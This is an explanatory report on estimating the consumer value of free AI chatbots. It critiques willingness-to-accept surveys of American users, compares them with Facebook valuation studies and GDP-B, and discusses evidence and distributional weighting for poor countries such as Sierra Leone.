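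Within rich countries, the best recent evidence on AI use is by occupation, which is only a rough guide to household income. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers reported which of their job's ten main tasks they did, and which of those they used AI for. Use was highest in management and professional jobs, especially in business, finance and computing, and lowest in personal services. More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% did in only one out of six.

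Many workers in personal services are low-paid, so the survey suggests that poor American households use AI less at work. It covers only people aged 18 to 64, so it leaves out older retired people, who make up part of the poorest fifth. Bick and colleagues also find signs that people who start using AI at work go on to use it outside work. A cleaner or care worker whose job gives them no reason to try AI may be slower to use it for a benefits form or a child's homework, even though a free version is on their phone.

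### Free tiers and cheap subscriptions

People with a phone and an internet connection can use the main chatbots for free, within limits. OpenAI also sells ChatGPT Go, a subscription priced between the free version and its premium plans. It lets users create images, upload larger files and have the chatbot remember more of a conversation. TechCabal's *OpenAI brings ChatGPT’s cheapest plan to Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa* gives a launch price of ₦7,000 a month in Nigeria, or $4.71 at the market exchange rate. In India, where OpenAI launched the plan in August 2025, it cost ₹399, about $4.60. The plan soon reached 89 countries.

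A price that seems low to Americans can be high for Nigerians, and market exchange rates hide the difference. A year of ChatGPT Go costs about $57, while a typical entry-level phone in sub-Saharan Africa cost $39 in 2024. Local pricing probably helps students and office workers in Lagos, but it leaves people near the poverty line with the free tier. If better models increasingly go to paying customers first, two people with the same app could be using AI of very different quality, and a count of users would not show the difference.

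### An AI answer can cost less than a web page

For people who already have a phone, AI may make information cheaper. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied 469 teachers and head teachers in Sierra Leone who could ask an AI chatbot questions through WhatsApp. The teachers sent 40,350 queries over 17 months, mostly asking for facts or explanations of concepts. The researchers entered a sample of these queries into the local version of Google and loaded the top five results as a phone would.

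The average web page used 2,499 kilobytes of data because it included images, advertisements and code. The average AI answer used 0.8 kilobytes, about 3,100 times less. At the local price of $1.01 a gigabyte, loading a thousand web pages cost $2.41. Data and computing for a thousand AI answers cost $30.70 in early 2022, $2.38 in 2023 and $0.30 in 2024, when an AI answer was 87% cheaper than a web page.

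A teacher who searches the web pays for the data, while the organisation running the chatbot pays for the computing, which accounts for almost all of the $0.30. The data for a thousand chatbot answers costs the teacher less than a tenth of a cent. Some of the chatbot's advantage comes from its short text format, since a web page with no images or advertisements would also use far less data.

The AI answers were also better than the search results. The researchers asked 25 teachers from around the world to rate both without knowing which was which. The teachers found inaccurate information in 10% of the AI answers and 31% of the search results, and rated the AI answers as more relevant and more helpful by more than a point on a five-point scale. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model far weaker than current ones. Only 2.2% of the websites in the search results had a Sierra Leonean address,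 which may be one reason teachers there seldom searched the web.

Use was steady but light. The median teacher sent about three queries a month, and the share of teachers active in a given month fell from 70% at the start to roughly 25% by the seventeenth month. These figures exclude 60 people who went through the training but never sent a query afterwards. However, 40% of the teachers in a follow-up survey had lent their phone to colleagues who wanted to use the chatbot.

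Teachers in Sierra Leone are poor by international standards, but they have salaries and can read English. Of those surveyed, 91% already used WhatsApp every day. The study therefore shows what AI can do for people who already have phones and can use them. Most of their schools had few other ways to get information. In 2020, only 6% of the country's primary schools had electricity and 1% had internet access, while 86% of all schools were within range of a mobile signal.

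The chatbot saves teachers very little money on data. Even if a teacher would have opened five web pages for each of three questions a month, the data would have cost less than four cents. An expenditure survey would never detect this saving, and it would have almost no weight in a price index. If the chatbot made a difference to these teachers, it was mainly by answering questions they would not otherwise have looked up.

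## How is the value of a free chatbot estimated?

Economists can value a service that has no price by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give it up. The smallest payment a person would take is their willingness to accept (WTA). This method can capture benefits that don't save people money, such as those of the chatbot in Sierra Leone. But the main estimates for AI cover American adults. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these adults' consumer surplus from generative AI was $172 billion a year in March 2026.

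### From one survey question to $172 billion

The team used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 2,000 Americans who had used generative AI, and kept 1,908 after cleaning the data. It asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum that a computer picked at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

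Each person answered only once, so the survey doesn't measure anyone's exact WTA. A user who turns down $50 could have any WTA above $50. But because the offers were random, the share of people who turned down each offer shows how WTA varies across users.

The next step was to fit a smooth curve, called a logit, to the answers:

share who accept an offer of p = Λ(α + β ln p), where Λ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

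The logarithm means that raising the offer from $10 to $20 has the same effect inside the brackets as raising it from $100 to $200. The share of users who would rather keep AI is everyone else:

K(p) = 1 / (1 + (p/m)^β), where m = e^(−α/β).

Half of users accept an offer of m, so m is the median willingness to accept (WTA). It was $11.48 a month in March 2026. The slope β measures how quickly the share of users who accept grows as the offer rises.

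The mean WTA is the area under K(p). Someone with a WTA of $30 keeps AI at every offer from zero to $30, and so adds $30 to the area (before dividing by the number of people). Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the area up to their highest offer, $500, and got a mean of $124.50. Anyone who would need more than $500 counts as needing $500.

To get a national total, they multiplied the mean by the number of users and by 12 months. Surveys by Bick and colleagues suggest that about 56% of Americans aged 18 to 64 use generative AI, or 115.33 million people:

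$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172.3 billion.

The estimate does not subtract subscription fees, because people who give up a paid plan also stop paying for it. If a plan is worth $50 a month to someone who pays $20, a monthly payment of $30 is enough to compensate them for losing it. Willingness to accept (WTA) therefore already equals consumer surplus, provided respondents consider the saving when they answer.

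The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports a later survey that put the total at $183 billion in July 2026, up 58% from $116 billion in July 2025. Average valuations fell slightly between March and July, so the growth in those months came entirely from new users. The average may have fallen because people who take up AI late use it less, which would lower it even if nobody's valuation changed.

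The April paper gives the 2025 median as $3.39 in a table but $2.27 in the text, and it reports that the number of users grew by 21% when its own figures imply 17%. Neither inconsistency affects the $172 billion figure.

### How the $500 limit sets the total

The mean WTA is about 11 times the median. Multiplying the median by the same number of users gives a total of only $16 billion. *What AI is actually worth*, by the blogger stevenc81, reaches the same figure.

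Strictly speaking, only the mean can be used to calculate a total. If nine people value a service at $1 each and a tenth values it at $991, the service is worth $1,000 to them together, but multiplying the median of $1 by ten people gives only $10. However, a good estimate of the mean depends on good information about the people who value the service most, and the AI survey has little.

The published median and mean together imply a slope β of about 0.41. (The paper's regression results point to nearly the same value.) At high prices, the share of users who keep AI is approximately (m/p)^β. When β is below 1, the area under such a curve up to a limit P grows roughly in proportion to P^(1−β), so it never stops growing as the limit rises. The curve has a finite mean only if β is greater than 1. With a slope of 0.41 the mean is infinite, and the researchers get a finite figure only because they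 stop at $500. The same curve gives very different totals with other limits:

| Highest valuation counted | Mean WTA per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $38 | $53 billion |
| $200 | $64 | $89 billion |
| $500 (as published) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $201 | $279 billion |
| No limit | Infinite | Infinite |

Nearly half of the published mean comes from the stretch between $200 and $500, where the survey made no offers at all.

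Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the limit as conservative because 12% of respondents refused even $500. It does understate the value to people who really would need $2,000. But the fitted curve implies that about 17.5% would refuse $500, well above the 12% who did, so the curve probably overstates the area near the top. These errors work in opposite directions, and the published figures don't show which is larger.

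People's reasons for refusing also matter. Some may depend on AI for their living, while others may dislike the question or doubt the offer. Suppose 5% of respondents would refuse any sum on principle, although AI is worth little to them. They would raise the mean by up to $25 and the national total by up to $35 billion, but barely change the median. Although 99.7% of respondents passed the survey's attention checks, those checks do not identify people who read the question carefully and refuse on principle.

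In their earlier work on Facebook, *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019), the same economists warned that "a small fraction of consumers with extreme valuations can have undue influence" on the whole curve, and relied on medians instead.

### How much did the value grow?

The limit may also explain part of the reported growth. The mean rose 27%, from $98 in 2025 to $124.50 in 2026. Collis's slides, *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, list the answers behind a $98 average. The share of users who preferred to keep AI fell from 55.9% at an offer of $1 to 27.5% at $150 and 12.2% at $400, the highest offer. Joining all the listed points with straight lines and measuring the area under them up to $400 gives almost exactly $98.

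So the 2025 mean seems to come from a curve that stops at $400, and the 2026 mean from one that stops at $500. If the 2026 curve also stopped at $400, its mean would be about $106, and the increase would be roughly 8% instead of 27%. This is somewhat uncertain because the slides date the survey to the end of 2024, while the paper dates its $98 to July 2025. The slides and the paper probably use the same data, since the slides imply a median of about $3.40, close to the paper's $3.39.

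In a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson put the surplus for 2024 at $97 billion. Collis's slides show that this earlier figure also used $98 a month, for each of 82.3 million users. The increase from $97 billion to $116 billion therefore reflects a larger count of users and no change in the value per user.

The rise in the median from $3.39 to $11.48 is better evidence of growth, because the top offer has little influence on it. But medians have varied a lot between surveys. A survey of 502 people in December 2024 found a median of $0.52 a month for all generative AI. At about the same time, a much larger project by members of the same team found a median of $25 for ChatGPT alone. These results are hard to reconcile, because access to ChatGPT alone should be worth no more to a user than access to all generative AI. Brynjolfsson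 (2025) called the $25 figure very preliminary in *GDP-B*, a conference talk.

The sample may also be unusually keen on AI. A quarter of respondents had a paid plan. If respondents were typical users, about 14% of all adults under 65 would have one. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, studied the card payments of 174 million American consumers and found that 2.9% were paying one of the four main providers in April 2026. Part of the gap arises because the survey also counted employer-paid plans and plans from other companies. The rest suggests that people who answer online surveys for money use AI more than most. That would inflate the average, because regular users' median valuation was $36.90 a month higher than that of infrequent users.

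The sample of poor American households is too small. Only 173 respondents had household incomes below $25,000, or about 25 for each of the seven offers.

### What people would accept and what they would pay

The survey could instead have asked how much people would pay to keep AI. The answers would almost certainly have been lower. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2019), in *GDP-B*, define the two measures using the least a household must spend on ordinary goods to reach living standard u at prices p when it also has free services z. Calling that amount c(u, p, z),

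- willingness to pay = c(u₀, p, 0) − c(u₀, p, z)
- willingness to accept = c(u₁, p, 0) − c(u₁, p, z)

where u₀ is the household's living standard without the free services and u₁ is its standard with them.

Willingness to pay is measured from the lower living standard a household has without the chatbot, and is limited by what the household can afford. Willingness to accept, the payment a household would require to give the chatbot up, has no such limit because the money comes from someone else. If a chatbot does something that nothing else on sale can replace, even a large payment may not make up for losing it. People also tend to mind losing something more than they value gaining it. And some people give very low answers, as a kind of protest, when asked to pay for a service they are used to getting free.

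WTA is the natural measure for people who already use AI, because it puts a value on what they would lose. Most of the world's poorest people don't use AI. A person with no phone has no chatbot to give up, so the survey question is meaningless to them.

Economists can ask people what they would pay for a service and then act on the answers. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised chatbots, participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random. Participants whose bid was at least the cost of providing it could subscribe at that cost, and the others got nothing. Since a bid had no effect on the price, participants had no reason to bid less than the subscription was worth to them. *How much is social media worth?* describes similar auctions, in which Facebook users bid for the payment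 they would need to stop using the site and also do best by answering honestly.

### Imaginary money and real money

The offer in the AI survey was hypothetical. Nobody received $50 or had to spend a month without ChatGPT, so respondents lost nothing by accepting or refusing.

In 2016 and 2017, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers offered Facebook users between $1 and $1,000 to stay off the site for a month. They told participants that they would act on one in every 200 participants' choices, and they checked that people had stayed off before paying them. The median amount users would accept was $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. With roughly 1,400 to 1,500 people in each survey, the 95% intervals were wide ($32 to $72 in the first year and $27 to $52 in the second), so the fall may be due to chance.

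According to Collis, people valued Facebook 3.5 times as highly when the offers were real as when they were hypothetical. The 2019 results fit that pattern. In a hypothetical survey in 2017, the median user would have given up all social media for a year for $322, which is less than the $453 needed for twelve months without Facebook alone at the rate from the real-money offers.

The usual worry is the reverse, that people exaggerate when they don't have to pay. A plausible explanation is that people find it easier to agree to leave Facebook when they don't actually have to do it. If the same ratio held for chatbots, the median of $11.48 would become about $40 a month, and the total based on the median would be about $56 billion. But there is no evidence that it does. Leaving Facebook cuts users off from friends, which may be harder to imagine in advance than losing a source of answers.

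A real-money experiment on AI would also be hard to enforce. Researchers can see when a Facebook friend was last online. Researchers in a Dutch laboratory study of other services planned to change participants' passwords and keep the new ones in sealed envelopes. But a person who agrees to give up every AI tool for a month could still open a chatbot without an account or read the AI summary above search results.

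When asked hypothetically, people who use AI more often, or use it at work, want more money to give it up. Facebook users likewise valued it more if they had more friends on it, and less if they also used Instagram or YouTube. These patterns are good evidence that valuations differ between users in sensible ways, but they would look the same if every valuation were three times as high, so they can't show whether the amounts are right.

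### Adding the value to GDP

In the simpler version of GDP-B, the proposed extension of GDP, one calculates

GDP-B growth = [(Y₁ + w₁z₁) / (Y₀ + w₀z₀)] / P − 1,

where Y is nominal GDP, w is what a year of the free service is worth to a user, z is the number of users and P is the GDP price index in the second period divided by its level in the first. If the service did not exist in the first period, w₀z₀ is zero.

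The 2019 GDP-B paper applies this to Facebook in the United States between 2003 and 2017. A median WTA of $42.17 a month, multiplied by 12 months and 202 million users, comes to $102 billion. Nominal GDP was $11.51 trillion in 2003 and prices rose by 31%, so Facebook adds

102 / (11,510 × 1.31) = 0.68 percentage points

to growth over the whole period, or about 0.05 points a year. Official growth averaged 1.83% a year.

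A more elaborate version uses a reservation price, w₀*, for the time before the service existed. It adds to official growth

(γw₀* − w₁)z₁ / [γY₀(1 + P/γ)],

where γ is one plus the rise in consumer prices. With a reservation price of $2,152 a year, Facebook adds 1.54 points over the period, or 0.11 a year. That reservation price leaves out the answers to the lowest and highest offers, $1 and $1,000. Including them raises it to $8,126 and the estimated gain in welfare from $231 billion to $1,013 billion, so the extreme answers matter as much here as they do for AI.

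The $102 billion and the $172 billion are not comparable because the Facebook example uses the median and the AI estimate uses the mean. Applying the 2019 paper's Facebook method to AI gives $16 billion. If US GDP is roughly $30 trillion, the rise in AI surplus between the 2025 and 2026 surveys would add about 0.2 percentage points to growth using the mean, or 0.04 using the median.

The claim that users gain far more than AI companies earn also depends on this choice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their estimate of $172 billion with worldwide revenue of $14.2 billion in 2025. The median-based estimate of $16 billion, for American users alone, is much closer to that revenue.

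Adding the two kinds of value together also creates a mismatch. GDP counts bread and electricity at the price people pay, which may be far less than they are worth, while GDP-B counts a chatbot at its full worth to the user. The mismatch matters less for measuring growth, since the value of bread beyond its price changes slowly, but it can make free services look large next to necessities. In the larger survey that Brynjolfsson described in his talk, household electricity and running water had among the highest median valuations. His team is collecting valuations for hundreds of ordinary goods as well as digital ones, which would allow a fairer comparison.

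### Habit and other people's habits

A person may demand a high price for giving something up because it does them good, or because they find it hard to stop. In his talk, Brynjolfsson cites *Digital Addiction*, a 2022 study by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, which found that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The share of the surplus that is false is probably smaller than 31%, because the hours people regret are likely worth less to them than the rest. Someone who wants to cut down might even gladly accept a small payment to give it up. The main problem is habits that people don't recognise or can't face breaking.

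Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the same is true of things people buy. GDP counts cigarettes at full price, and in their larger survey cigarettes have a low median valuation but a high mean, because smokers value them so much. This is a good defence of GDP-B as an extension of GDP, but they also present WTA as a measure of well-being, and the argument supports that use less well.

They suggest varying how long people must go without a service. If much of the loss is the discomfort of stopping, people should want less money per month for a long break than for a short one. The evidence on Facebook is mixed. Users wanted 2.7 times as much for two weeks as for one, but in hypothetical surveys they wanted only about ten times as much for a year as for a month. Applying the second ratio to AI would lower the annual total from $172 billion to about $144 billion. The AI paper suggests instead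 that people could want more for a year without AI than for twelve separate months. The paper has no data on longer periods, so either is possible.

Addiction doesn't seem to be the biggest concern for most chatbot use. In the March survey, 83.5% of users looked for information and 21.7% used AI for self-expression, which includes chatting and role play. Dependence is more plausible among those who used it for self-expression.

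Willingness-to-accept (WTA) surveys can overstate a product's value when people use it mainly because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments with real incentives on college students who used TikTok or Instagram. By the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, the platforms made students better off. When the researchers included the harm to people who are left out, the effect was negative. Many active users would have preferred the platform not to exist. They wanted to be paid to leave because leaving on their own would cut them off, and an ordinary WTA survey would count the payment they asked for as a benefit of the platform.

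In the GDP-B paper, the median payment Dutch students would accept to give up WhatsApp for a month was €536, and several said they could not reach their friends without it. The paper concedes that the loss would be much smaller if everyone moved to another app together. But 71% of the students also used Skype, which reached part of the same network, and its median value was only €0.18. From this the paper concludes that WhatsApp's value comes from more than its network. This is not a strong argument, since Skype may have been worth so little because students could already reach everyone on WhatsApp.

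This objection applies less to a chatbot, which answers a question about a leaf disease equally well whether or not the user's neighbours use it. It does apply when people use AI to compete with each other. If every job applicant uses AI to polish a cover letter, none of them may have a better chance than before, but any one applicant who stopped would be worse off. Nobody seems to have measured how much of AI's value comes from keeping up with competitors in this way.

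### Substitutes, wages and people outside the survey

Chatbots are increasingly easy to substitute for one another. Egan and colleagues find that the main providers keep only 20–45% of paying customers for a year, and that customers switch more when a company releases a new model. Asking people to value each chatbot separately and adding up the answers would give too low a total, because people would answer knowing they still had the others. The AI survey avoids this by asking about all AI tools at once.

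Substitutes outside AI are harder to account for. A user who gives up chatbots can go back to a search engine, so their WTA should measure only the advantage of AI over search. But AI may also weaken the alternatives. If a free chatbot drives a local tutor out of business, or draws away a useful website's visitors until it closes, users depend more on AI and want more money to give it up. Measured surplus then rises, although they may be no better off than before AI arrived. The GDP-B paper acknowledges that the net gain should allow for changes in the value of substitutes, which requires surveys before and after the change.

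Adding up the value of many services raises a similar problem. In Brynjolfsson's talk, the surplus from 24 digital categories totals $900 a month, about 18% of average American income. That total accounts for substitutes within a category, such as rival map apps, but not between categories, such as social media and news.

Some of the value is also already in people's pay, so adding WTA to income would count it twice, as with the weather forecast that saves a harvest. Almost half of the AI users surveyed used it for their job. Evidence from older services suggests that this effect can be large. In 2017 the median American internet user wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, partly because many people need them for work, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers suggest. The blogger stevenc81 would exclude all work use, arguing that it belongs in business accounts. That goes too far,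 since AI can also make a job less tedious without raising anyone's pay.

A WTA survey also leaves out effects on people who do not take it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest telling respondents about such effects to see whether their valuations change. That could show how much users care about harm to others, but not how large the harm is. When demand from data centres raises the price of memory chips, a family in Sierra Leone may have to put off buying its first phone. Neither the chip makers' gain nor the American chatbot users' surplus includes that family's loss.

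## Do free digital services benefit the poor more than the rich?

A free service costs poor and rich people the same, so it could narrow the gap between them. The largest test of this idea covers services older than chatbots. In *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries and concluded that Facebook, Google Search and eight other services reduce inequality both within and between countries. The survey included no low-income countries, only the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan, South Korea and eight countries in Europe.

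### Ten services in 13 countries

The researchers offered each person a sum, picked at random from nine amounts between $5 and $100, to stop using Facebook for a month. They told respondents that the offer might be real, and Facebook's records showed who had left. Of the users offered $5, 81% refused, as did 24% of those offered $100. The median user wanted $31, with country medians ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway.

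The researchers picked 379 people to deactivate their accounts, but only 113 did so and got paid. Some may have changed their minds, but others may have missed the email or given up on a process that took at least eight clicks.

The team used rankings to value the other nine services. Respondents saw three options at a time, such as losing Google Search for a month, losing Snapchat for a month or earning $50 less, and chose the best and the worst. Google Search was the hardest to give up, harder even than meeting friends in person, and Snapchat was the easiest. The researchers then estimated each service's value by scaling Facebook's dollar value up or down according to how the service compared with it.

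Some respondents answered carelessly. Of the 16,061 who got a question that included two sums of money, a third did not choose sensibly between the sums, and the researchers dropped these respondents from the sample. Another 7,691 people never got such a question and stayed in the sample. If they were equally careless, about one in seven of the remaining respondents gave unreliable answers.

The ten services came to $2.52 trillion a year, or 5.95% of the 13 countries' combined GDP. About half of that, $1.29 trillion, went to Americans. Facebook accounts for $246 billion of the total (the paper also gives $284 billion in one place), so roughly nine-tenths of the total depends on the hypothetical rankings. These rankings show which losses people mind more, and by how much, but they have no natural zero, so concluding that one service is worth twice as much as another requires a further assumption.

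The $2.52 trillion cannot be compared with the $172 billion estimate for generative AI in the United States, because it rests on medians and the AI estimate on a mean. Using medians for both, AI is worth $16 billion a year to Americans and Facebook $137 billion. But the choice of statistic matters a great deal here. A curve drawn through the two refusal rates above, counting no valuation above $100, gives a mean of roughly $43 a month for Facebook. With the same limit, the mean for AI is $38. So the median Facebook user valued the service nearly three times as highly as the median AI user did, while the two means are close. (The Facebook offers were also real and the AI offers hypothetical.)

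Four of the eight authors worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company, and a fifth had worked there during the research. The two lead academics had received unrestricted gifts from the company. Meta had no veto over the published results, according to ScienceBlog, but it has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Only Meta could draw a representative sample of Facebook users and check whether they had left.

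Brynjolfsson et al. (2022) expected about 70,000 responses from 15 countries in their registered plan, *Measuring How Users Value Meta's Family of Apps and Other Digital Goods*. The study ended up with fewer respondents, which matters little, and two fewer countries, which matters more because the comparison has only 13 data points. It was still a working paper in April 2026, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues cited it in their paper on AI.

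### A larger share of a smaller income

To compare countries, Brynjolfsson and colleagues expressed the median user's valuation of the ten services as a percentage of GDP per head. They then estimated how that percentage changes as countries get richer:

| | Change for each extra $10,000 of GDP per head | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ten services, countries weighted by Facebook users | −2.09 points | below 0.001 |
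| Ten services, countries weighted equally | −1.11 points | 0.068 |
| Facebook only, countries weighted by Facebook users | −0.19 points | 0.001 |
| Facebook only, countries weighted equally | −0.12 points | 0.028 |

Weighting countries by users makes sense for describing the average user, but it gives the United States a large influence on the slope. With equal weights, the result for the ten services is weak, and only 17.1% of simulations that allowed for uncertainty in each country's valuation gave a statistically significant result. The evidence is stronger for Facebook alone, the service for which people got real offers, but the effect is much smaller. NBER's *Estimating Consumer Welfare Gains from Free Online Services* (2023) reports the main conclusion without the weaker, equally weighted result.

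Even a statistically reliable negative slope would not show that people in poorer countries benefit more from these services. Suppose users everywhere valued Facebook at the overall median of $31 a month, or $372 a year. That is 3.7% of an income of $10,000 and 0.6% of an income of $60,000. The percentage falls as income rises whenever the dollar value grows more slowly than income.

In dollars, users in richer countries sometimes gain far more. The median Norwegian required about five times as much money as the median Romanian to give up Facebook. Norway's GDP per head was also about five times Romania's in 2020, at roughly $67,000 against $13,000, so the value of a year of Facebook was about 1% of GDP per head in both countries. The downward slope in this share as GDP per head rises must therefore come from the other countries.

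The percentages may also exaggerate the benefit to users in poorer countries. Each is the value to Facebook users divided by the average income of the whole population. Where fewer people are online, those who are tend to be richer than average, so their gain would be a smaller percentage of their own incomes.

The share of income is still worth knowing, because $372 makes more difference to someone who has $10,000 than to someone who has $100,000. If both gain $372, the gap between them stays at $90,000, but the richer person goes from having 10 times as much to having 9.7 times as much. In this limited sense, a free service reduces inequality if both people use it.

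Many people don't use free digital services. On average, 59.4% of the population used Facebook each month in the 13 countries surveyed, and the survey doesn't cover the rest. Suppose 90% of people in a rich country and 27% in a poor one use a service worth $372 a year to each user. The average gain is $335 a person in the rich country and $100 in the poor one. The gain could still be a larger share of income in the poor country, but 73% of its people would have gained nothing, and they would probably include most of the poorest.

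### Rich and poor users in the same country

Time spent on a free service is a poor guide to how much people value it. The third of Facebook users who spent the most time on the site were there about 13 times as long as the third who spent the least, but their median valuation of it was only about twice as high ($40.61 a month against $19.72). One would expect poorer people to use free services more, because an hour online costs a low-wage worker less in lost pay, but heavier use alone wouldn't show how much more they benefit.

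Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that users in poorer areas valued Facebook about as highly as users in wealthier areas. They did not know users' incomes, so they used an index that estimates the wealth of areas 2.4 kilometres across from data such as satellite images and mobile phone networks. Its creators calibrated it with household surveys from 56 low- and middle-income countries, but most of the countries in the Facebook study are rich. Facebook also had to estimate where people lived, and even in the United States it identified the right zip code at most 68% of the time.

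Putting people in the wrong group makes the groups look more alike than they are, so errors like these could hide a tendency for wealthier people to value Facebook more, as the paper acknowledges. Its data on education are more convincing because respondents reported their own schooling. Users with secondary education or less valued Facebook about as highly as college graduates did, with no statistically significant difference. Homeowners and renters also valued it similarly.

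The pattern varied between services. Google Search was worth most to users in the wealthiest third of areas, and TikTok to users in the poorest third. Most of these differences were too small to distinguish from chance. AI chatbots are more like search engines than like TikTok, which is a reason not to assume that they benefit the poor more than the rich.

The American AI survey is more direct because respondents reported their household income. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that users with higher incomes were somewhat less likely to accept money to give up AI, which means they valued it more. The effect was statistically significant when the researchers controlled only for characteristics such as age, sex and education. It fell by about half and was no longer significant when they also controlled for how people used AI, including how often and whether for work.

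The paper concludes that income is only weakly related to the value people get from AI. Its first result, which doesn't control for how often people use AI, is better for judging who benefits. If poorer Americans get less from AI because they use it less often, that is part of the difference between rich and poor, and controlling for use removes it. The sample also leaves out everyone who has never used AI. Still, the relation is weak enough that AI is probably worth a larger share of income to poor American households that use it than to rich ones.

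### Applying American values to the world's poorest

American users' mean valuation of a chatbot, $124.50 a month, comes to $1,494 a year. A person living exactly at the international poverty line consumes $3.00 a day, or $1,095 a year. If all 811 million people below the line valued a chatbot as much as the average American user, their combined valuation would be $1.2 trillion a year, more than everything they consume. The line is in 2021 prices, but updating it for American inflation raises it only to about $1,300 a year. The gap is even greater at market exchange rates. Björkegren and colleagues give Sierra Leone's GDP per head as $509 in 2021, about a third of the American figure for one chatbot.

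A person's willingness to accept can exceed their income. For example, someone might refuse any sum to give up their only source of clean water. But because each dollar is worth more to a poor person, they usually accept less money than a rich person would to give up something equally useful.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a person's well-being is ln y + b, where y is yearly consumption and b is the benefit of a chatbot. The logarithm means that a 1% rise in consumption improves everyone's life by the same amount, whether they are rich or poor. The payment W that makes up for losing the chatbot satisfies

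ln(y + W) = ln y + b, so W = y(eᵇ − 1).

If a free service benefits two people equally, the payment each would want for giving it up is proportional to their consumption. For a chatbot that does each person as much good as a 5% rise in consumption, an American who consumes $30,000 a year will want $1,500, while a person at the poverty line will want $55.

Willingness to pay also depends on income. In the same model, the person at the line would pay at most $52. *Economies of scale and the equity-efficiency trade-off* (2026), a study of piped water in rural Bangladesh, shows how researchers measure willingness to pay with real purchases. Each household answered yes-or-no questions about the most it would pay for a connection. It then drew an envelope containing a voucher with a price, and could keep the voucher only if that price was no higher than its stated maximum. Prices ranged from zero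 to just over $107, the expected cost of connecting one household. According to the study, what a household will pay partly reflects its wealth.

Economists who have to use values from one country in another often adjust them for income:

value in poor country = value in rich country × (income in poor country / income in rich country)^η.

The exponent η is the percentage by which the value rises when income rises by 1%. For someone at the poverty line, starting from $1,494 for an American who consumes $30,000, the formula gives:

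| η | Yearly value of a chatbot at the poverty line |
|---|---|
| 0 (same dollar value for everyone) | $1,494 |
| 0.5 | $285 |
| 1 (same share of income for everyone) | $55 |

In the Facebook study, comparisons within countries suggest an η near 0, while the medians for Romania and Norway imply an η of about 1. Even Mexico, the poorest country in the sample, has an average income several times the poverty line, so applying either value to the world's poorest means extrapolating far outside the data.

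Adjusting for income can't capture differences in how people use a free service or how well it meets their needs. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that early users of AI chatbots in poorer countries used them more for schooling, while those in richer countries used them more for leisure. A pupil with no textbooks may get more from a chatbot than an American who uses it to plan holidays. But a chatbot that works badly in the pupil's language, or gives advice the family can't afford to follow, may be worth very little.

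### Distributional weights

Adding up dollar values treats a dollar as equally important whoever receives it. Because the rich can name higher prices, their preferences then count for more. Economists can correct for this with distributional weights, which multiply each person's gain or loss by

weight = (reference income / person's income)^ε.

The number ε (epsilon) sets how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer. With ε = 0, an extra dollar counts the same for everyone. With ε = 1, it counts twice as much for someone with half the income, and with ε = 2, it counts four times as much.

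The choice can reverse a conclusion. Take the $16 billion yearly gain to American AI users, based on the median, and assume for simplicity that each user consumes $30,000 a year. Then suppose that AI's demand for memory chips makes phones more expensive, costing 100 million people at the poverty line a hypothetical $10 each a year.

| ε | Weight on a dollar at the poverty line | Gain to American users | Loss at the poverty line |
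|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $16 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | 27 | $16 billion | $27 billion |
| 2 | 751 | $16 billion | $751 billion |

Without weights, the American gain is 16 times the loss. With weights at ε = 1, the loss is larger than the gain. Using the mean-based gain of $172 billion, the loss is larger only at ε = 2. The result therefore depends on both the weights and how the researchers treat a few very high valuations.

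Economists can estimate part of ε from behaviour, such as how much risk people take with their income. The rest is a moral judgment about how much priority the poor should have. Measuring a benefit as a share of income, as the Facebook study does, sets ε to 1. Adding up dollars is no more neutral, because it sets ε to 0 and so values a dollar equally whoever receives it.

Weights also magnify any error in the values they multiply. If an analyst applies the American figure of $1,494 to a person at the poverty line and then weights it with ε = 1, the chatbot appears to be worth about $41,000 a year to someone who consumes $1,095 a year. The benefit to a person who cannot use a chatbot is zero with any weight.

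### What is known about AI's value in poor countries

There seems to be no published study of how much people in a low-income country would have to be paid to give up AI. Researchers have mostly looked at how people use it. *How people use ChatGPT*, for example, analyses the conversations of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, none of which is as poor as Sierra Leone. The Sierra Leone chatbot study measured use and costs, but not how much teachers valued the chatbot.

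The closest thing to a market price comes from AfriGPT, a service that the mobile operator Africell sells in Sierra Leone and elsewhere. It answers questions by text message and works on basic phones without internet access. Unlimited messages cost $0.44 a month or $0.03 a day, according to Levine's *Millions of People Are Using LLMs Who Have Never Googled Anything*. Many customers buy a single day every few months and use the service heavily that day.

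At $0.44 a month, a year of AfriGPT costs $5.28, less than 0.4% of the American valuation of $1,494. The two figures measure different things, because a price is only a lower limit on what the service is worth to its buyers, some of whom might pay much more. AfriGPT is also a far weaker product than the chatbots Americans use, because each question and answer has to fit into 160 characters and the service does not use earlier messages when it answers.

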